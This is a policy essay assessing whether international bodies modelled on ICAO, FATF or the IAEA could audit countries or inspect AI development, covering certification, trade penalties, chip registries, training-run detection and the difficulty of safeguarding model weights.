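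Engineers can often set safety thresholds for ordinary products from long experience of accidents. Nobody has that experience with frontier models, so a committee that set a threshold for them would mostly be deciding how much danger the public should bear. Elected governments should make that decision, even if a standards committee then specifies how to test whether models meet the threshold.

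## Could an agency audit countries, as aviation and anti-money-laundering bodies do?

If elected governments decide how much danger from AI to accept, each will want to know whether the others enforce their own rules. ISO can't tell them, because it doesn't check what a country does with its standards. But ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) audit governments, not companies, and report what they find to other governments. A country suffers financially from a bad result when those governments, or the world's banks, act on it.

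### How ICAO gets a government to fix its regulator

Fifty-two governments spent about a month in Chicago in 1944 negotiating the convention that created ICAO. The convention recognises that every state controls the airspace above its territory, so an airline needs permission from each country it flies to. ICAO's influence depends more on this requirement than on any power of its own.

ICAO's council of 36 states adopts the safety standards. The full membership elects the council every three years and reserves one group of seats for the states that matter most in air transport. A state can depart from a standard, but Article 38 of the convention requires it to tell ICAO immediately how its practice differs. When the council amends a standard, a state that won't follow the amendment has 60 days to give notice. This right to opt out makes standards easier to adopt, since no government has to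 accept one it can't meet.

The weak point is that many states don't properly report their differences from ICAO standards. ICAO describes the reporting as "not entirely satisfactory". Its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach Results*, which covers 2022 to 2024, found that only a little over 60 per cent of audited states had an effective system for reporting differences.

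For its first half-century, ICAO had standards but no compulsory audits. In 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began checking whether other countries' regulators met ICAO's standards, and ICAO started auditing all its members in 1999. The United States was therefore already prepared to turn airlines away from a large market before the international audits existed. Proposals to build an AI agency first and find the enforcement later would reverse this order.

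ICAO's auditors don't examine airlines or airports. They examine the government authority that is supposed to oversee them, using a long list of standard questions (790 in the edition they used until mid-2025). Does the law let inspectors board an aircraft? Does the authority have enough qualified staff? When inspectors find a defect, does anybody make the airline repair it? The score is simple:

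effective implementation (%) = satisfactory answers ÷ applicable questions × 100

A country that builds no aircraft skips the questions about aircraft design. If 700 questions apply to it and 480 answers are satisfactory, it scores 68.6 per cent, which is about the world average. States score higher for their laws than for what they do in practice. At the end of 2024 they averaged 78 per cent for having an aviation law and 57 per cent for resolving safety problems.

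ICAO's most serious finding is a "significant safety concern", which means that a state is letting an airline, for example, keep flying without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk to international aviation. All member states receive the details and decide for themselves what to do. At the end of 2024, nine such concerns remained unresolved in six countries, according to ICAO (2025): Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe.

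Other governments can impose restrictions when a country falls short of international standards, as the United States did with Mexico. In May 2021 the FAA decided that Mexico's aviation regulator didn't meet ICAO's standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but couldn't add new ones, and American airlines had to stop selling seats on their Mexican partners' flights under their own flight numbers. Mexico needed more than two years to get its rating back. The restrictions hurt Mexican airlines, which gave them a good reason to press their government to fix the regulator's failings.

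Some evidence suggests that the audits measure the right things. AeroSafety World (2010), an industry magazine, reported that countries with poor audit scores tended to be in the places with the worst safety records. Poor countries are likely to have both weak regulators and worse airports, so the correlation doesn't prove that audits prevent crashes. Not every country improves, either. Over the past decade, ICAO counted 50 repeat audits in which the score rose, by about 21 points on average, and 39 in which it fell, by about 15.

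### How FATF does it without a treaty

The G7 countries set up FATF in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no treaty behind it. Its 40 recommendations tell governments, for example, to make banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and governments put them into national law. (Banking has another example of standards without a treaty. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, agrees how much capital banks should hold, and its members then write the rules into their own regulations.)

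FATF's evaluations are peer reviews. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) describes the procedure. Member governments volunteer about five experts, who study the country's laws and then visit for about ten working days. They judge whether the rules exist and whether they work. At least 27 weeks later, the members discuss the draft report at a plenary meeting, where they have the final say over its content and wording.

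FATF publishes two lists three times a year. Countries on the "grey list" have serious deficiencies but are working with FATF to correct them. Countries on the "black list" aren't cooperating enough, and FATF calls on other countries to take countermeasures against them. In February 2021 the grey list had nineteen countries and the black list had two, Iran and North Korea.

Grey-listing puts pressure on a country through banks, without imposing any formal restrictions. A bank in a small country usually can't make dollar payments itself, so it keeps an account with a large foreign bank, called a correspondent, which makes them on its behalf. When FATF lists the country, the correspondent's compliance software raises the country's risk rating. The correspondent then has to ask more questions about each payment, and may decide the business isn't worth the trouble.

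### What a place on the grey list costs

It is hard to measure the effect of listing, because FATF lists countries with weak institutions, and investors may be leaving those countries anyway. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper, tried to separate the two. They collected quarterly data for 2000 to 2017 on 89 countries, mostly emerging and developing economies. Missing data reduced the main sample to 81, of which 28 had been on the grey list. Their model was:

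capital inflow = α × listed + controls + a fixed effect for each country + error

Here "listed" is 1 in the quarters around a listing and 0 otherwise, so α is the effect of listing. Many other things affect investment, such as exchange rates, credit ratings and American interest rates, and counting their variations and combinations, Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 possible controls. To choose among them, they used lasso, a machine learning method that keeps the variables that predict best and drops the rest. They ran it once to find what predicts capital inflows and again to find what predicts listing, then put all the selected variables into an ordinary regression. The second run picks up variables whose omission would make listing look more harmful than it is.

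Listing reduces capital inflows by an estimated 7.6 per cent of quarterly GDP, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 4.6 to 10.5. Foreign direct investment, portfolio investment and other flows, such as bank loans, each fell by roughly 3 per cent of quarterly GDP. A country that produces $100 billion a year would receive about $1.9 billion less per quarter around the time of listing.

That is a very large effect, but there are reasons for caution. Only about 0.7 per cent of the observations were listings. When Kida and Paetzold counted one quarter on each side of the announcement instead of three, the estimate fell to 4.8 per cent. Several earlier studies had found little or no effect.

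Lagarda and Verastegui, at the Inter-American Development Bank, used data on 45 listed countries up to 2024 and found a smaller fall in inflows, of 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. They also tested for a sudden change at publication and found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. After a country left the list, it recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of what it had lost, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have closed.

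So listing probably does hurt, but how much is still uncertain. For AI, it matters that Lagarda and Verastegui found the damage concentrated in emerging and developing economies, and that Kida and Paetzold left China out of their sample because it is so unusual. Neither study shows what would happen if FATF listed the United States or China. Both also measured lost investment, not whether criminals laundered less money.

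### Certifying countries for AI

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) applies this model to AI. Two of its twelve authors worked at Microsoft. The paper proposes an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards for national regulation and certify countries that meet them. The organization would not cover military AI, on the grounds that arms control is slower and harder.

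To get a certificate, a country might have to license the development and release of any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, the companies that train such models, and large data centres. The paper suggests 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations as an example threshold. Many fairly ordinary models have since passed it, so the organisation would have to keep updating the threshold. National regulators would deal with the companies. A small country without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies, but would still impose any penalties itself.

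Members would enforce certification through their own trade laws. Each would ban imports of AI products that an uncertified country helped make, and could also refuse to export AI chips and models to such countries. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification. Sanctions are normally weakened because each country wants the others to bear the cost of imposing them, but under this rule a member that quietly kept trading would risk its own certificate.

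The same rule makes the system fragile, as they admit. If one very large market left, other members might leave too so that they could keep trading with it.

Trager and colleagues cite the records of ICAO and FATF to support the plan. The world had 41 civil aviation accidents in 1944 and 23 in 2019, although the number of passengers had grown many thousandfold. Compliance with FATF's recommendations rose from 36 per cent of countries in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. Engines, radar and pilot training also improved over the 75 years of the aviation comparison, so ICAO deserves only some of the credit. The rise in FATF compliance shows that governments changed their rules, but Trager and colleagues acknowledge that trends in money laundering are hard to assess.

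### A country loses its certificate

Imagine a medium-sized country with one large AI laboratory and a regulator with twenty staff. Auditors discover that the regulator licensed the laboratory's latest model without looking at its test results. The country promises to do better, doesn't, and loses its certificate. Under the strict version of the plan, this follows:

| What stops | Who stops it | Who bears the cost |
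|---|---|---|
| Foreign sales of the laboratory's models | Governments of member countries | The laboratory, and foreign customers who must switch to another model |
| Exports of other products that contain or rely on those models | The same governments | Exporters who had nothing to do with the failure |
| Deliveries of new AI chips | Governments of the countries that make or sell them | The laboratory, and the chip companies that lose a customer |
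| Access to foreign models and data centres | Foreign AI and cloud companies, on their governments' orders | Ordinary businesses in the uncertified country |

Competing laboratories in certified countries would gain customers, so some members might be a little too keen to withdraw the certificate.

The second row would create the most pressure and the most injustice. A company in the country that used the laboratory's model to write some of its hospital scheduling software could lose its export markets because a regulator it doesn't control failed to read a file. Well-run airlines also suffer for a bad regulator, but the damage stays within aviation. AI is in so many products that a broad ban could come close to a general trade embargo, and governments would hesitate to impose one over a paperwork failure. A ban on only the laboratory's models and services would be easier to use. Members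 could also copy the FAA's treatment of Mexico and block new models while existing ones stay on sale.

The ban does not remove the model that the regulator failed to check. The laboratory can still sell it at home and in countries outside the system, and can keep training on the chips it already owns. The ban works only if the loss of business persuades the government to hire more staff and read the test results, which it probably would in a medium-sized country that wants to export.

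If the country were the United States, businesses in the agency's member countries would have to give up many of the best models, and members that rely on American chips and cloud services would be threatening their own supplier. It is hard to imagine them carrying out the threat.

### A model doesn't have to land

Aviation and banking both have a point of entry that a foreign government or company controls. An aircraft has to land in a foreign city to serve it, and officials there can refuse permission. A bank that wants to send dollars abroad needs another bank to accept them.

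Some AI products have one as well. A company that sells access to a model over the internet needs customers who can pay it, and member governments could forbid their companies to buy. Determined individuals would find a way around the ban, but the seller would still lose its large customers. The American licence requirement for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 showed that a government can restrict the distribution of a model made by a company in its own country. A foreign government would have had fewer ways to make Anthropic obey.

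Models that anyone can download are much harder to restrict. Once people have copies, there is no shipment to stop, and a company can run the model on its own machines without telling anyone. Products made with AI are also hard to check, because a customs officer can't tell by looking at a piece of software which model helped to write it. Trager and colleagues mention the certification of sustainable timber, where auditors follow the wood through every company that handles it, and say that similar methods exist for digital goods. These methods might work for large companies that keep good records, but they wouldn't do much about somebody who had a reason to lie.

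How much this leakage matters depends on the purpose of the ban. A ban with many holes is enough if members want to take income from a badly regulated laboratory. But restricting market access is the wrong tool for keeping a dangerous model away from terrorists, because even one downloaded copy may be too many.

### Chips, clouds and customers

The best reply to these objections is that building a frontier model still requires physical goods that cross borders. Trager and colleagues point out that a chip, unlike an algorithm, can be in only one place at a time. Companies in only a few countries make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. If those countries required a certificate for exports, a laboratory in an uncertified country would struggle to build its next data centre. Cloud companies could act much like correspondent banks by refusing to rent it computing power.

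This leverage is real but limited. It affects future models more than existing ones, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Controlling access to chips also gives countries a reason to make their own, as China has been doing under American export controls. And the United States and its partners hold most of the leverage, so a certificate that controlled access to chips could easily look like an American export licence issued in an international agency's name.

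Access to customers is spread more evenly. Companies such as Apple and Google, for example, adopted the European Union's privacy rules to keep their European business. A group that included the EU, Japan, India and Britain could make certification valuable even without the United States. Trager and colleagues also cite research finding that international treaties with a trade element were much more likely to achieve their aims. This suggests that trade penalties could help, though governments may agree to them more readily when they already expect to comply.

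### What would the auditors measure?

Everyone in aviation wants to avoid crashes. A crash is public, it often kills people from several countries, and investigators can usually work out what happened. ICAO can therefore compare its audit scores with the accident record to see whether its audit questions are useful.

An AI agency could check whether a country's regulator has a legal mandate, enough staff and the power to stop a release. It couldn't yet show that countries with high scores have fewer AI disasters, because there is no long record of such disasters. There may never be one for the catastrophes that safety researchers worry about most, because the aim is to prevent even one. Governments also disagree about what counts as harm. For example, only some treat a chatbot that criticises the ruling party as a safety problem.

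The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets anti-money-laundering standards, can't easily show that its recommendations reduce money laundering, because nobody knows how much money criminals launder. An AI agency would have the same difficulty showing that its rules improve safety. FATF has become powerful anyway, because banks and investors act on its lists of countries with weak controls. An AI agency could probably gain power in a similar way, but it might then spend years making governments adopt expensive rules that don't make anyone safer, with little evidence from which to discover the mistake.

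### The largest economies would be on both sides

FATF can pressure a small country because it has the support of the United States, the EU and the other big financial centres, which host the banks that every other country needs. An AI agency would most need the support of the same countries whose laboratories most need monitoring.

Auditing countries on AI using ICAO's questions would be awkward. The questions cover eight things: a law, detailed regulations, a properly funded authority, qualified staff, technical guidance, licensing, continuing surveillance, and a way to resolve problems. The US government's AI testing centre has some qualified staff and publishes guidance, but it has no statute of its own, licenses nothing, and can't make a company submit a model. An honest auditor would probably have to refuse the United States a certificate. China might do better on paper, since it requires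 security assessments before companies offer chatbots to the public, although these focus heavily on political content. The United States would be unlikely to join an agency that began by announcing these results.

The older bodies have been firm with middle-sized powers. FATF put Turkey on its grey list in 2021 and South Africa in 2023, although both were members. It was gentler with the United States. In 2016 it gave American rules on disclosing company owners its lowest rating, because people could easily set up companies there without revealing who owned them, but it didn't list the country. Congress enacted a law in January 2021 requiring companies to report their owners to the Treasury, but the requirement took effect only in January 2024, and the Treasury exempted American companies in 2025. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over its invasion of Ukraine, but didn't put it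 on the grey list or the black list that year.

Russia did worse at ICAO, where it has a significant safety concern against it and lost its council seat in 2022. But this is a weak precedent for disciplining a great power by audit. Western governments had already closed their airspace to Russian airlines because of the war, so Russia had little left to lose from the finding.

Trager and colleagues recognise that the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than over aviation. They suggest reserving board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology. That might bring in the United States and China, but it would also put them in a good position to block a finding against themselves.

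An agency that could discipline every country except the two leaders would still be useful. Companies may otherwise move to whichever country has the weakest rules, and the threat of losing a certificate could stop smaller countries from weakening their rules to attract them. This is a more modest job than controlling the frontier of AI, and ICAO and FATF are decent models for it.

### Who sends the auditors?

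Audited governments have a good deal of influence over the audits. ICAO asks member states to nominate the auditors on its roster, who numbered 114 at the end of 2024. Governments including those of the United States, China and France also lend it staff for long periods. ICAO (2025) acknowledges that its audit programmes have become more dependent on voluntary contributions of money and people. States can also ask for a delay, which helps a government that expects a bad result. They postponed ten safety activities between 2022 and 2024, and asked to postpone about 30 per cent of ICAO's separate audits of aviation security.

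The two bodies also differ in what they publish. ICAO shares its safety findings with all members but puts serious security concerns on a restricted portal, presumably because they would help a hijacker. FATF publishes its evaluations once its members have agreed on the wording. An AI agency could follow both examples by publishing whether a country's regulator has the necessary powers and staff, while restricting the details of any exploitable weakness.

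Finding auditors would be harder. Aviation has retired inspectors in dozens of countries, while most people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. The AI safety institutes could lend staff, but most of those experts would come from a few rich countries, and a Chinese laboratory would have doubts about an American auditor. Trager and colleagues also worry that auditors could take technical secrets home or that an intruder could steal the agency's files.

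Under one proposal, national regulators would see the laboratories' models and training methods, and the agency would audit only the regulators. This protects secrets well and is probably the only arrangement that the leading countries would consider. But the agency would know only what the regulators chose to show it. Auditors could discover that a regulator was understaffed or careless, but to detect a government helping its laboratory hide a training run, they would have to inspect the data centre itself.

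## Could an agency inspect AI as the IAEA inspects nuclear material?

ICAO's auditors check whether a government's regulator does its job, whereas the IAEA sends inspectors into nuclear plants to check whether the government itself is cheating. The IAEA is therefore the obvious example for people who want an AI agency with real powers, although many who cite it want something milder.

### What people have asked for

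In May 2023 Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI published a post about governing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than human experts. They wanted an international authority to oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards, and restrict how companies released their models. Individual countries would still decide matters such as what a chatbot may say. The next month António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said he would favour an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. He liked the IAEA's mixture of expertise and limited regulatory powers, but pointed out that only member states could create such an agency.

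Altman returned to the idea in New Delhi in February 2026, this time calling for "something like an IAEA" to coordinate countries and respond quickly to events. His remarks, as reported in Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), didn't mention inspections. In September Ivonne A-Baki, a diplomat running to succeed Guterres, told the news agency AFP that governments should regulate AI as they do nuclear weapons, and that the United States and China needed to reach an understanding. She proposed neither an agency nor inspections in the interview, which Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026) carried in Lithuanian. In November Guterres called for a framework with independent oversight, but he mentioned nuclear energy only alongside aviation and medicine, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

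Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA and was a candidate for UN secretary-general, is skeptical of global AI governance. In an interview for RIA Novosti's *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), he doubted that anyone could put everything happening in Russia, China and the United States "in one bag" and claim to govern it. He would rather agree on some common criteria and get minimum guarantees from the leading companies, much as the IAEA works with Rosatom, the Russian state nuclear company.

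Only the OpenAI post plainly asked for inspectors. But its version of the proposal deserves the closest look, because inspectors distinguish the IAEA from bodies with weaker powers.

### How nuclear safeguards work

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, most countries have promised never to build nuclear weapons. The treaty also obliges them to sign a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that covers all their nuclear material. The government declares how much it has and where, and gives the agency the designs of its plants. Each plant then keeps accounts, and inspectors compare them with what they find:

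material unaccounted for = (opening stock + arrivals − departures) − closing stock

If a plutonium store starts the year with 100 kilograms, receives 20 and ships 15, it should hold 105. If the operator measures only 104.6, the missing 0.4 kilograms could be a measurement error, residue in a pipe, or theft. Inspectors weigh some containers themselves, send samples to a laboratory, and judge whether ordinary measurement error could explain the gap.

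The IAEA bases its detection goals on the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one bomb. It is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of that much fresh, weapon-usable material within about a month. This is hard at a large plant. If a plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities.

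Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras. A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container since the last visit, and a camera shows whether anyone has moved it. As long as both work, inspectors don't have to measure everything again. The agency calls this "continuity of knowledge", which can be very difficult to restore after a long gap.

All of this was designed mainly for material that a country had declared. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret enrichment programme, partly at a site they had been visiting regularly. The agency responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which countries can choose to sign. Those that sign declare much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of centrifuges, and let inspectors visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors can wipe surfaces with a cloth and look for particles of uranium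 or plutonium, which are very hard to clean away.

When inspectors find a breach, they report it to the director general, who reports it to the agency's Board of Governors. The Board's 35 member states can declare that a country has broken its agreement and refer it to the UN Security Council. The agency can withdraw technical help or suspend a member's privileges, but it can't impose trade sanctions or use force. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) stresses that the agency simply provides information to governments and the Council. The Council can order sanctions if none of its five permanent members vetoes them, and each government then has to apply them.

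North Korea's case shows that enforcement can fail even when detection succeeds. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had once extracted a small amount of plutonium. The agency's samples indicated that it had done so several times, and inspectors asked to see two waste sites. North Korea refused, and in 1993 the IAEA's Board referred the case to the Security Council, which urged North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. A later agreement with the United States collapsed, and in 2006 North Korea tested a bomb.

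### Iran since 2002

Iran has tested nearly every part of the system. In 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work. Once inspectors knew where to look, they found that Iran had broken its obligations. The IAEA's Board referred the case to the Security Council in 2006, and years of sanctions and negotiations followed.

Under the resulting deal in 2015, Iran limited its enrichment and accepted much closer monitoring in return for relief from sanctions. The aim was to keep Iran about a year away from a bomb if it decided to build one, so that other countries would have time to react. Inspectors confirmed that Iran was complying, both before the United States withdrew in 2018 and for a time afterward. But they couldn't keep the United States in the deal, and as American sanctions increased, Iran began to exceed the limits.

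In 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and withheld the recordings from the agency's cameras. According to Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, Grossi told the Board that the lack of access to monitoring equipment was seriously compromising the agency's ability to keep track. Inspectors could still measure the declared uranium. The agency estimated that by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. At that level, 42 kilograms contain 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which is one significant quantity, so Iran had more than ten. It would probably have enriched the uranium further before using it in a weapon.

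On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board declared Iran in breach of its obligations. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, and the United States later joined in. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency still doesn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

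IAEA (2025) reported that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November 2025, but Iran has kept them out of the bombed ones. Iran International's *IAEA wants full reengagement with Iran, chief says* (2025) reports that the Board demanded an account of the enriched uranium "without delay". A second war began on 28 February 2026 and damaged more nuclear facilities. A year and a half after the first strikes, the uranium is still unaccounted for. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in the latest quarter inspectors visited only the power station at Bushehr.

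Governments have decided what to do about Iran's enriched uranium without waiting for the IAEA. A memorandum that American officials read to journalists in June 2026 required Iran at least to dilute the uranium in exchange for sanctions waivers, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Inspectors didn't set these terms, though they might check the dilution.

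In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who likes the idea of such an agency, sensibly points out that the bombing in the first war went ahead even though hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions. He also describes a "last mile" problem, which is that inspectors could measure Iran's uranium but couldn't see whether its leaders had decided to build a weapon. The American and Israeli governments apparently disagreed about whether they had.

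A country that tells inspectors where its most valuable nuclear material is may also be telling an enemy what to bomb. Iran now has a strong reason to keep its remaining uranium hidden, whatever it intends to do with it. Governments would be just as reluctant to inform an AI agency if they thought a list of their data centres, or of weaknesses in the centres' security, might reach a rival.

### Counting chips

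Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the chips are easier to control than uranium. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters monitor has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing them.

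Whether an inspector could catch a secret training run depends on how long it takes:

days = operations ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × 86,400)

Belfield uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which was larger than any training run when he wrote, though the largest models have since passed it. A chip with a top speed of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, about that of Nvidia's H100, does roughly 3.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations in a day (86,400 seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation, meaning that it achieves 40 per cent of its top speed in practice. A run of that size therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days. The table assumes that each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment.

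| Chips | Length of the run | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 140 megawatts |
| 20,000 | 145 days | 28 megawatts |
| 5,000 | 579 days | 7 megawatts |

The largest site would be hard to hide because it needs as much power as a small city, and satellites could detect its construction. But inspectors who came every three months could miss the entire training run, so they would need instruments that report continuously. A site with 5,000 chips would be far harder to find because it looks much like an ordinary commercial data centre. If inspectors knew about it, though, one visit a year would be enough to catch the run in progress.

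These figures make inspection look easier than it is, because chips several times faster than the H100 are already on sale and training methods keep improving. If better methods halved the computation needed each year, then in three years 5,000 of the same chips could train an equally capable model in 72 days. A developer could also split the training between several small sites. Belfield concedes that his case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or if companies learned to train models across scattered data centres.

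An agency could apply the IAEA's accounting equation to chips. Belfield proposes giving each advanced chip a unique identity and entering it in a registry. Owners would record every sale and transfer, and auditors would check random samples. In one way this would be easier than nuclear accounting, because inspectors can count chips exactly but can only estimate the plutonium dissolved in a tank.

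The equation also suggests a significant quantity for chips. A secret run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations lasting a year would need about 7,900 such chips (2.9 million chip-days divided by 365), so an agency that wanted to rule one out would have to notice if 8,000 went missing. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024 alone. A registry would therefore start without a reliable count of existing chips. The IAEA faced this problem in South Africa, which joined the NPT in 1991 after secretly building six bombs. Inspectors reconstructed years of production records to check the country's declaration, and they succeeded largely because South Africa helped them.

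Inspectors who find the chips still can't tell what they are being used for. A uranium particle enriched to 90 per cent is suspicious wherever it is found, but the same chip can be used to train a dangerous model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. Belfield describes a proposal for auditors to send cryptographic puzzles to chips at random. If a chip took too long to respond, it might be busy with a training run that the company hadn't declared. The auditor would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what for. Inspectors would also have to visit to check that nobody had tampered with the chips, and compare what they found with the company's usage reports.

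This approach suits the long first stage of training better than the later stages, where companies now use a lot of computation to improve a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding its successes. Much of that work is running the model, so from outside it can look very much like serving customers.

### Why the accounts fail for weights

Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. Whoever has the weights can run the model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive.

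Nuclear accounting works because plutonium that arrives in one place must have left another. Model weights can be copied without reducing the owner's stock. If a company declares one copy of its weights and a spy makes another, the company still has one copy and has recorded no departures. The amount unaccounted for is zero, however many times the weights are stolen, so better measurement can't solve the problem.

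Seals and cameras don't help much either, because a thief can send the file over a network. An agency could instead inspect companies' security. Brundage suggests that inspectors make sure nobody is taking weights out of large data centres on thumb drives. They could also check who has access to the weights and how much data leaves the building. Belfield cites RAND's five-level security scale and reports that in 2024 no company had reached the third level, at which it could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Inspectors can certify that a company has reached a certain level, which is useful before a theft but doesn't show whether one has happened.

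Access to chips limits what a thief can do with stolen model weights. Serving millions of people takes a large data centre, but a few servers are enough to run one copy of a model, and one copy might be enough to plan a cyberattack. Once a company has released a model for anyone to download, an agency can no longer safeguard its weights.

An AI agency could therefore look for large new training runs and check whether companies guard their models properly. But it couldn't do the IAEA's main job of giving other countries some assurance that a government doesn't possess something it has promised not to have.

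### The case against the nuclear model

Afina and Lewis's main technical objection, in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023), is that AI is intangible. Nuclear weapons require rare materials that leave measurable traces, while AI is general-purpose software that is spreading everywhere. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy similarly called verification technically almost impossible because of secrecy and the huge number of users. They are right about finished models, but Afina and Lewis also accept that training can require supercomputers and heavy investment, which inspectors could look for. Brundage expects that an agency could track the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but would find the top hundred much harder and the top thousand harder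 still. How much this difficulty matters depends on how quickly smaller developers catch up with the leaders.

Private companies own many of the nuclear plants that the IAEA inspects, for example in Japan. This weakens another objection from critics, that governments built the bomb whereas companies lead in AI. The government signs the safeguards agreement and then requires the companies on its territory to let inspectors in. AI lacks such a national law, so the US government would first have to give itself powers over AI companies that it could then share with foreign inspectors.

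Companies would worry about inspectors learning their secrets. Firms that enriched uranium with centrifuges had the same fear about their designs. In the early 1980s the countries concerned reached a compromise that let inspectors enter the centrifuge halls at short notice, but only a limited number of times a year. By contrast, the United States rejected a proposed verification system for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly to protect proprietary information, according to Wasil and colleagues. AI is more like biology in this respect, because a few pages of notes about a training method could be worth a great deal to a competitor.

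A more serious problem is that people disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas Hiroshima ended that disagreement about nuclear weapons. Afina and Lewis wrote in June 2023 that there was no hard scientific evidence that AI posed a catastrophic risk. Wasil (2024) agreed in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* that experts still disputed whether, when and how such threats would appear. Governments have since become more worried, as the American restrictions on Mythos and Fable showed. Brundage says that almost nobody wants AI to escape human control or help people make biological weapons, so countries might at least agree on rules about those two dangers.

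A government can consider a capability dangerous in other people's hands and still want it for itself. The NSA was reportedly using an early version of Mythos two months before the restrictions. Countries felt the same way about nuclear weapons, and many gave up the option only because their neighbours did too. Wider agreement that AI is dangerous could even make governments more eager to have the most powerful models first.

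The speed of AI development counts against the IAEA model because an agency needs rules that stay sensible for years. The IAEA has used 8 kilograms of plutonium as its benchmark for decades, and although some critics consider it too high, the physics hasn't changed. A computing threshold can go out of date within a year, so a treaty would have to let technical staff revise it without every parliament ratifying the change. That is possible, but governments would be agreeing to limits they hadn't seen.

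An agency also needs time to react. Iran's nuclear deal was designed to give other countries about a year. Brundage thinks that some important changes in AI could leave only hours, minutes or even seconds, for example if a company switches off a safety feature that was slowing down its automated research. He admits that nobody knows, and that the most dangerous activities may take months. Building a large data centre certainly takes months, so an agency could give fairly early warning that someone was acquiring the means to train a powerful model, but perhaps no warning that they had changed how they used it. Brundage hopes that AI auditors might watch for such changes, but they would have to be trustworthy, and governments would have to believe that they were.

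Finally, critics in the works that Hatz reviewed often bring up the IAEA's own record. Afina and Lewis oppose using the agency as a model for AI, but they judge it less harshly than many do. They call its safeguards extraordinarily successful apart from Iraq, and in 2023 they thought it had helped to prevent proliferation everywhere it found a breach except in North Korea, "including thus far in Iran". The last three years have made that judgement look optimistic.

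A fairer test is to compare treaties that have inspectors with one that doesn't. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of it until defectors exposed the work. Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential. The comparison is imperfect because a biological weapon can come from a small laboratory that even inspectors would struggle to find. Inspection powers can also go unused. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can launch a "challenge inspection" within 12 hours of giving notice, but no member has ever asked for one.

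Wasil also points out that countries' compliance with agreements rises and falls with politics, and that an AI agreement wouldn't have to last forever to be useful. It might succeed even if it later broke down, provided it gave researchers ten or thirty years to learn how to build very powerful systems safely. However, the Iran deal worked fully for only two years.

### The missing treaty

Even if inspectors could find every large data centre and work out what it was doing, they would need a rule to check it against. The IAEA's inspectors know what counts as a breach because countries have signed the NPT and the safeguards agreements that follow from it. No treaty forbids countries from training frontier models, so an AI inspector who found a training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations would have no breach to report.

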